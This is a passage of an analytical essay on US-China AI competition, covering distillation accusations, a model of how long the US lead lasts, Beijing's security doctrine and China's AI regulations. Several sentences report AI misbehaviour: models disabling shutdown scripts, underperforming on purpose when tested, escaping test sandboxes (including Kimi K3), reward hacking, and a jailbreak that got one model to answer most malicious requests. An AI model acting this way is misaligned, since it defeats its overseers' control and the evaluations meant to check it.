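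The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies say the companies reach the models through shared premium accounts and through resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from.

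The agencies' most important claim for premise 2 is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes their development "significantly shorter". They infer that it is the core from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and they don't estimate how many months it saves. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens are a small share, although worked reasoning probably teaches a model more per token than ordinary web text. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. This error is a reason for caution about the details, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

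OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which also covers an April White House memo on the subject. In September Anthropic went further and accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' questions to Claude. 24tv.ua's *Афера десятиліття*, a Ukrainian report on Anthropic's findings, reports that Moonshot forwarded more than 23 million requests between May and July through 5,380 fake accounts, and that DeepSeek forwarded 12.1 million in two weeks of July. If this is accurate, losing access to Claude would have hurt both services immediately. However, these counts do not measure how much the companies' models learned, because a company can forward a question without training on the answer.

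China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' report as baseless the next day. It called distillation a neutral and common technique that American developers also use on Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. American companies also distil one another's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's output. So the two governments disagree mainly about how much Chinese companies distil and whether it is theft.

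Independent researchers had raised a separate doubt in July, before the agencies published their allegations. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they saw no evidence of distillation behind K3, and some pointed to its technical innovations. Those innovations do not rule out distillation, because a model can contain both original engineering and copied answers.

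American companies can make it harder for Chinese firms to copy their models themselves. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and watching for accounts that run around the clock, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also suggest quietly giving suspected copiers altered answers or a weaker model, though this would also hurt honest customers flagged by mistake. A law requiring identity checks would burden American developers but also slow Chinese ones.

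Requiring a test before release can also slow AI development in both countries. Outsiders cannot distil a model while it awaits approval, but its developer can already use it. The rule could therefore delay Chinese copying more than it delays American development.

### Following without copying

A follower has an advantage even if it never copies the leader's outputs, because the leader has already shown which methods work. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, and Amodei judged that it essentially replicated o1. OpenAI had shown users only o1's final answers, not its reasoning. However, R1 does not clearly demonstrate a follower's advantage without copying, because the US agencies now say that DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of American models. Amodei took no position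 on whether it did.

Published research and open-weight models spread knowledge in a similar way. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. Restricting such releases would take a source away from everyone, including Chinese developers. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Amodei expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, so if American progress slowed, those companies could recover some ground by learning from Chinese work. That becomes harder if, as Anthropic reports, Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed.

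### Market access and imitation

American rules also bind Chinese companies that sell to American customers. This gives Washington some influence over closed Chinese models and over American cloud companies that host open-weight ones, but little over models that users download and run themselves. The influence also depends on how much a company needs American revenue, and a developer that gives its model away earns little from American users.

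The last channel is imitation, since an American testing standard could give Chinese regulators a working example and weaken Chinese companies' complaint that safety makes them lose ground. No evidence yet shows that an American rule on frontier AI has had this effect. In September, a discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* considered whether Chinese developers would slow down too, and its summary describes Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) and Moonshot as "turning the crank". According to the same discussion, Chinese military secrets were reaching Claude through the resellers, which gives Beijing a reason to cut that link itself.

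### How dependence changes the arithmetic

Let *f* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on progress at the American frontier. If a rule slows American developers by a fraction *s*, they advance at 1 − *s* of their former pace, and Chinese developers at 1 − *fs* of theirs. The difference is the rate at which the gap closes:

(1 − *fs*) − (1 − *s*) = *s*(1 − *f*)

A lead of *T* months then lasts *T*/[*s*(1 − *f*)] months. When *f* = 0, China's pace never changes.

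| Share *f* | 4-month lead, 10% slowdown | 8-month lead, 10% slowdown | 4-month lead, full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 months | 80 months | 4 months |
| 0.25 | 53 months | 107 months | 5.3 months |
| 0.5 | 80 months | 160 months | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 160 months | 320 months | 16 months |

The formula treats *f* as fixed, but a follower has less to copy the closer it gets. If the copied part of Chinese progress instead shrinks in proportion to the gap, the lead would settle at *T*(1 − *s*/*f*) as long as *s* is smaller than *f*. With *f* = 0.5 at the start, a 10% slowdown would reduce a 4-month lead to 3.2 months. The lead would then hold steady because Chinese developers would be copying just enough to match the slower American pace. A full pause would still eliminate the lead in about five and a half months. This is the strict form of the fast-follower argument, which holds that copying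 can bring a country close to the frontier, but that the country has to make faster progress of its own to pass it. Under either assumption, dependence on American models makes a modest slowdown much safer and a long unilateral pause only a little safer.

Nobody has measured *f* well, but a forecast by Anthropic implies a value. It says that closing off distillation and evasive access to chips could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. For the lead to grow from about six months in May 2026 to 18 months sometime in 2028, Chinese developers would have to advance at 40% to 60% of the American pace. The two channels together would account for roughly half of China's progress. Anthropic wants both channels closed, however, and part of the effect comes from chips, which a safety rule would not affect, so the *f* that matters for regulation should be lower.

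Better evidence could come from training records. A developer that trained the same model with and without distilled data could compare the results, and Chinese companies may already have done so privately. Outsiders could test two predictions. If *f* is high, Chinese progress should slow after an American company blocks a large group of accounts, and China's lag should be longer on skills found only in unreleased American models than on skills that anyone can query. The November chip rule will complicate these tests, because any slowdown in 2027 could come from a shortage of chips instead.

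### Effects in the other direction

A US slowdown could also speed China up, because researchers and investors who find American rules too restrictive might go elsewhere. This is a form of leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to places where the rule does not apply. If leakage raises China's pace by a fraction *l*, the gap closes at *s*(1 − *f*) + *l*. With a 10% slowdown and *f* = 0.5, a gain of only 5% in China's pace would cancel the whole benefit of China's dependence.

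*l* is hard to estimate and probably varies a great deal with the rule. Few people would emigrate over a duty to publish a safety policy, but a year-long halt would leave many researchers with little to do. Most of the leading Chinese-origin researchers whom Qian traced had stayed in the United States, but at a time when it had the best models and the most chips. Researchers who did leave might go to London or Abu Dhabi instead of China, which would weaken the United States without helping China as much. Developers could not avoid a rule by moving their work abroad if it applied to every model sold in the United States.

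Customers can switch models faster than researchers can move. If American companies release new models more slowly, some users will turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper and often good enough. That would help China catch up only if the extra use paid for more training, and Anthropic notes that investors already doubt whether Chinese developers can earn much from their models. The harm to safety could come sooner. When CAISI tested a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common technique for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A testing rule that moved users from tested American models to untested Chinese ones would therefore prevent less harm than intended, even if the American lead did not shrink.

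## Why China treats AI leadership as national security

China's leaders have tied AI to national security since at least July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Their reasons bear on premise 3, the claim that China would not restrain itself by its own rules or by agreement. Officials see AI as a source of national power, worry that China needs foreign chips to build it, and fear that it could endanger political stability. The first two reasons mostly push China to go faster. The third gives the government a motive to hold AI back, though so far that motive has applied mainly to how people use AI and much less to the training of frontier models.

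### What Beijing means by security

Xi introduced his "holistic approach to national security" in April 2014. It extends national security beyond armies and borders to the economy, culture, technology, food and other areas, and treats political security, meaning Communist Party rule, as fundamental. Party study materials now list about twenty fields of security, including AI.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about an unreliable model, a foreign hacker or a threat to the Party, but a translator has to choose one English word. Foreign readers can therefore mistake a statement about censorship for one about runaway AI, or the reverse.

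Party leaders applied the doctrine to AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. At a meeting Xi chaired in May 2023, they linked protecting political security with better governance of internet data and AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023). Later that year the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that AI might "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape", Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. The government's first white paper on national security, published on 12 May 2025, restated the holistic approach and again treated political security as its foundation.

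The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, adds the principle of coordinating development and security. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, published in the Party journal Qiushi in April, State Security Minister Chen (2026) explained that neither can last without the other. This leaves open which one an official should prefer when a safety rule would slow an AI company down. Chen gave the two equal weight in Qiushi, although StratNews Global read an earlier article of his as a sign that the new plan would put security before the economy.

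### AI as national power

In its 2017 plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to seize the "strategic initiative" to protect its national security. It aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 and asked military and civilian researchers to share results and resources. The State Council justified these aims partly by saying that the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security.

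On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen top leaders, held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. Xi told them that China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to Georgetown University's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the phrase as "gain the advantage", and *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, used "competitive edge". The Chinese noun, *youshi*, can mean any of these. "Superiority" suggests a wish to dominate, whereas most governments want an advantage for their industries, so the phrase alone doesn't show how ambitious Beijing is.

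Chen wrote in Qiushi that technological competition between the great powers had entered its most intense period, one of "close-quarters combat". His example was the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he said AI had helped to identify targets and support commanders' decisions. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) emphasises the military part of his article. A government that expects AI to decide battles will see falling behind in AI as a military danger, and this is the strongest pressure on China to race.

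### Dependence on foreign chips

In 2017, five years before the United States restricted China's access to AI chips, the State Council listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. In 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on chips and foundational software, so that China would have an "autonomously controllable" system. The newsletter Sinocism called the session more bad news for Nvidia. If Beijing regards reliance on American chips as a weakness, it has a reason to steer companies away from them even when Washington permits the sale. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits during the new Five-Year Plan.

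Chen returned to the subject in a September 2026 article for a magazine that China's internet regulator publishes. He warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, "monopolize" industry standards and build closed ecosystems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his complaint that some Chinese users send sensitive information abroad by processing it with foreign AI products.

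This concern primarily drives a race in chip manufacturing. It also limits the agreements Beijing could accept, because promising to slow down while American export controls stayed in force would look like promising to remain second. But it gives Washington something to offer, since relief from the controls might be worth a good deal to China. Americans who see chips as their main source of influence would be reluctant to trade that influence away, though.

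### AI as a danger to political stability

Most of Chen's September article was about threats to China at home. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June. He feared that "hostile forces" would use AI-generated text, images and video, along with automated accounts, to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. He called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and to write malicious software, which puts critical infrastructure at risk.

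Unemployment is another worry. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* argues that the Party watches closely for what angers people online, partly because its censorship keeps it attuned to public feeling. He describes a robotaxi incident that came as anxiety about work was growing, though he admits that his account of the public mood rests largely on impressions. In June 2026 the state-run Workers' Daily called for a "dam" to protect labour rights. According to The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights*, the government has reportedly warned employers, especially technology companies, against cutting jobs openly.

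These fears encourage restrictions, but mainly on what chatbots may say, where data may go and whom companies may dismiss. A developer could obey all these limits and still train a larger model every few months. Chen wants stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and faster legislation, but he also wants to accelerate development through more research into chips and software.

The government also uses AI to keep order. The 2017 planners expected it to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" early enough for officials to respond, and they considered it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. Chen wants his ministry to modernise with AI and real-time surveillance. Fear of unrest can therefore lead the state to build more AI as well as to restrict it.

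The stability concern could still become a reason to slow frontier training. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a very capable system might escape human control, they would have to conclude it might escape the Party's control too. Chen's article treats the dangers mainly as matters of political control, foreign threats and rivalry, as Business Standard notes. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* cites China's standards agency and internet regulator, which want AI development monitored because the technology may go beyond human control.

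### Racing to human-level AI or spreading AI through the economy

Observers disagree about China's goal in AI. Some think Beijing is racing the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Others think it mainly wants to put good-enough AI into factories, hospitals and government offices before other countries do.

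The best evidence for the second view is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It aims for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025) describes six key actions to bring AI into fields including research, industry and public welfare. The main numerical targets in the 2017 plan were also commercial, with the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. None of these targets measures model capability, and neither policy sets a date for human-level AI.

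Senior Chinese scientists defend this emphasis. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a cybersecurity conference in Chengdu in January 2026 that the AI contest was a marathon with a blurred finish line. He argued that the country that spread AI at scale most efficiently would win, whoever made the breakthroughs (Ma, in the Chinese-language Global Times, 2026). He made this argument while calling for better safety work, saying that the public will not dare to use AI, and power companies and banks will not dare to promote it, until they know how safe it is. His view that safety speeds up adoption is close to the opposite of premise 1.

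Spending also gives the second view some support. The Next Web cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China. But that figure excludes government money, which plays a larger role in China.

Those who think China is racing can point to the State Council's 2017 goals of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology and making breakthroughs in brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence by 2030. They can also point to the ambitions of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was aiming beyond AGI at superintelligence. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is more capable than many routine factory or office tasks require. These companies' goals don't necessarily reflect government policy, but Beijing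 has let them pursue those goals.

The two aims also support each other. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, describes AI Plus as a flywheel in which innovation and application drive each other. If that is right, a country could spread AI first and use the revenue and experience to compete at the frontier later.

China's shortage of chips makes its intentions harder to read, because a government that wanted AGI but still lacked the chips for the training runs would talk about adoption, just as one that cared only about adoption would. The Daily Jagran (2026) contrasts an American focus on AGI with a Chinese focus on wide industrial use. That is a fair description of current policy, but it doesn't show what Beijing would do with more compute. A better test would be how China allocates chips when it gets more of them. If the state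 gathered them in one place for a single developer's training run, that would suggest a race to AGI, while spreading them among cloud companies that serve factories and hospitals would suggest a focus on adoption. Outsiders might miss a secret programme, but it would need many chips and a lot of electricity.

On the public evidence, the Chinese state has put adoption first, while its leading companies work on the frontier with its consent. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, an agreement that limited only the very largest training runs would do fairly little harm to its plans, because factories and hospitals could meet most of the AI Plus targets with models that already exist or soon will. Limits on open-weight models or on the total supply of chips would do much more harm, since wide adoption needs cheap models and the hardware to run them. If Beijing is racing for AGI, it would probably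 accept a limit only if it could verify that the United States was slowing down too, and only on terms that did not make the American lead permanent.

Neither goal gives China a reason to slow down just because the United States does, although Chinese developers would then have less American work to copy. Xi, Chen and the 2017 planners all called for risk control alongside faster development, and none proposed slowing frontier training. The official texts therefore support premise 3's prediction that China will not slow down unprompted. They give much less support to its claim that China will not slow down by agreement.

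### Beijing's reply to the American slowdown calls

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, the same weekend Chen's article appeared, although Business Standard found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. When a reporter asked about the essay two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest.

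Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents Guo's remarks as a response to company heads who had called for slower AI development. It leaves out that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, which The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) includes. In the remarks that both outlets quote, Guo asked all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development" and did not say whether development should slow. Someone who read only Xinhua's report could easily conclude that he had rejected a slowdown.

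The Commerce Ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy, though Trump played down the calls to slow AI. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, offered a reason for taking the post so seriously. He said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation.

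Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, attacked the plan's logic of seeking China's eventual cooperation while holding the country back with chip restrictions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest in the plan.

Experts whom Qi interviewed for Global Times argued that American calls to slow down and refusals to do so both aim to contain China. In their view, officials such as Johnson and Bessent want to preserve American hegemony by pressing ahead, and the companies by persuading others to wait. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

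This charge is partly accurate because Amodei and the officials who rejected his slowdown all want a wider American lead. But a wish to contain China cannot explain the whole plan. Amodei also asked American companies to accept outside evaluators and a slower pace, neither of which hinders Chinese developers. Ma gave no evidence for his claim that nobody will slow down, which is a prediction about motives.

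A China Daily commentary quoted by Tom's Hardware was just as suspicious but more open to cooperation. It argued that Amodei and the executives who backed him wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, and it complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". But it also called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned official dialogue on AI safety. The Chinese replies object mainly to a slowdown on American terms and leave room for one on equal terms, though nobody in Beijing offered one.

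### China's international offer

In July 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal built on Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April, when he said that AI could be an "international public good" and that China should help poorer countries build up their technology. Xi also wanted governments to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, which they could do through the new organisation.

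At the same conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and called it a "symphony of international cooperation". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also criticised governments that stretch the concept of national security, though his own doctrine extends it to some twenty fields. At the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, which would give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), an essay for the Party newspaper People's Daily, presents such contributions as a form of leadership.

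Many governments value a free model they can run on their own computers more than an American promise of safety. China benefits too, because countries that build on Qwen or Kimi have a reason to favour Chinese standards, and a large group of foreign users makes China harder to isolate.

However, Li's proposal does not adequately answer premise 3. It offers cooperation, common rules and wider access, but sets no limit on how capable a model may become. Its emphasis on open-source AI could even make a later limit harder to enforce, since nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. China's willingness to join international bodies is therefore only weak evidence that it would accept a cap on frontier development.

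Public speeches alone would suggest that the United States is less willing than China to accept international rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in a session that Xi chaired, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that its "bad elements" needed careful management.

### The same language in Washington

Officials and experts in the two countries describe the contest in very similar terms.

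| Belief | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership in AI is vital | China must "win superiority" (Xi, 2025) | "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Trump, 2026) |
| A rival's lead is dangerous | Leading countries may "monopolize" standards (Chen, 2026) | A Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (Amodei, 2026) |
| The rival will not slow down | American companies will "keep running" (Ma, 2026) | "China will overlap us" (Johnson, 2026) |

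The two countries' positions are unequal, even though they use similar language. The United States leads in chips and models and can deny both to China, while China has no comparable leverage over American AI developers. The Party also treats criticism of its rule as a security threat, and American AI policy has no close counterpart to this. The table cannot capture why an American might fear what an authoritarian government would do with superior AI, or why a Chinese official might feel threatened after watching Washington restrict one generation of chips after another.

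The resemblance still matters because each side uses the other's statements as evidence. China's 2017 planners cited developed countries' strategies to justify their own, and American officials now cite China's ambitions as a reason to reject a moratorium. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher whom Qi quotes, said that Americans always assume others "will do to them what they would do to others". Chen assumes much the same about the United States when he expects any country that leads in AI to use its position against China.

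## China's own AI rules

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails on AI is false. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to satisfy the government before opening a chatbot to the public, and no US federal law requires this. But premise 3 is about restraint in building frontier models, so it matters whether each rule applies to building a model or only to releasing it.

### The binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote most of the rules, often jointly with other ministries. It began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news and products an app shows. Since March 2022, a provider whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The provider must describe what the algorithm does and assess its risks. In January 2023 the CAC extended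 this requirement to tools that generate text, images, audio or video.

The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and make providers responsible for what their models produce. Training data must come from lawful sources. Among other things, output must not incite people to overthrow the state. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A service that can sway public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing, in practice before release. Regulators can reject a filing, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the system as a licensing regime. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 346 services.

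Since 1 September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content. They must add a visible or audible label wherever the content might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, mainly because of the labelling duties and new rules for particular sectors.

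The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI. It promises state support for research, training data and computing power, along with ethical norms and risk monitoring. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the clause adds no new legal requirements.

Rules on human-like AI services followed on 15 July 2026. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, and they ban AI partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. The CAC's December 2025 draft would also have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when a user threatened suicide.

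### One chatbot from training to release

In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical guide that sets specific numbers for many of the duties of companies building chatbots. A later national standard builds on the guide.

The company needs no permit to start training, and no rule limits how many chips it uses or how large the model can be. But staff must inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. They must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

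The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Once a model is trained, a company's employees can use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Even a model that did most of its developer's research could therefore stay outside the measures as long as the company kept it in-house.

Before opening the chatbot to the public, the company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and ask the model at least 1,000 of them. The company must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so the company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

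The company then files its algorithm and submits its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the assessment to Beijing. If regulators accept the filing, the company can launch the service, but it must label the output and verify users' identities. If it later adds a virtual girlfriend, the rules on human-like services also apply, and it must prevent minors from using that feature.

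Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. Waiting for permission kept the first model from most customers for months, but it did not stop Baidu from developing a stronger one, Ernie 4.0, which it presented in October.

The pass marks are also better suited to preventing political embarrassment than catastrophe. The questions that a model should refuse cover 17 risks in two groups, violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination. A 95% refusal rate would be dangerously low for questions about weapons, because someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The guide sets no pass mark for models that help with biological or chemical weapons, or for AI that might deceive people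 or copy itself. It only has an instruction for providers to pay attention to these dangers.

### The non-binding work on catastrophic risk

Chinese regulators discuss loss of control in more detail in non-binding documents. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. It said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Framework 2.0 is not binding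 but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). This was two days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo dismissed the American warnings as fear-mongering. The next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

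TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes dangerous behaviour that developers and testers have already reported. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and some broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. The framework calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself and for research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. But it makes innovation the "first priority". It also lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

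In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard would turn some of this advice into law, but its effect on frontier work would depend on whether it covered agents that a company uses internally.

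Chinese standards bodies otherwise give loss of control limited attention. A TC260 report on agents proposes limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene, but it mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures. A separate guide to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute behind the flywheel account of AI Plus, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority based on factors such as severity and likelihood, according to AI Safety in China.

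Chinese companies have also made safety promises that no regulator enforces. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by an industry alliance led by CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models, but did not specify a level of risk at which they would stop training. Zhipu had gone further at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when it signed an international pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below a set threshold.

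The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research institutes, is similarly limited. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). It gives foreign researchers someone to talk to, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

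### What Chinese developers test and publish

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. If so, they have little reason to test thoroughly for risks that the binding rules barely mention. Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions can undermine safety, presumably because a company short of chips has fewer to spare for testing.

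Much of the published testing comes from outside the companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses the frontier risks of AI models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. CAICT tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the government is also building a safety benchmark for large models, though the concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

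Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports results from the group's own monitoring of frontier models. In May the group found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. That month Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that Kimi K3 had got around the sandbox, the closed environment in which the institute was testing it.

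There are signs of change. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a safety department. DeepSeek has described how it reduces reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. These precautions are useful, and a staged release does slow a company somewhat, but they don't show that any Chinese developer has delayed training because of a test result.

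### Training, internal use and pace

None of China's binding AI rules caps the size of a training run, restricts internal use or slows frontier work. California's SB 53 does not cap training either, but it covers internal use, which China's generative AI measures exclude.

| Stage | China's binding rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lawful, screened data; no limit on compute | Published safety policy; no limit on compute |
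| Internal use | Exempt from the generative AI measures | Reports to the state on catastrophic risk |
| Public release | Security assessment and accepted filing | Published report on the model; no approval needed |
| After release | Labels, removal of illegal output | Reports of serious safety incidents |

China came closest to regulating by scale in the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would require a company to get a licence before transferring a frontier model abroad if the model had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. But the Chinese draft would still let companies train and use such models at home. It would ban exports of AI that is especially good at cyberattacks,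 escaping sandboxes and copying itself, but China has not forbidden anyone to build such systems.

The controls could still slow Chinese companies indirectly by making them lose foreign customers. The Straits Times expects the controls to hamper development, because companies are training larger models and Alibaba plans some with five to ten trillion parameters. Open-source models would qualify for automatic licences, so the burden could be mostly paperwork. Companies already have to register covered transfers before making them, and *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) suggests that Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

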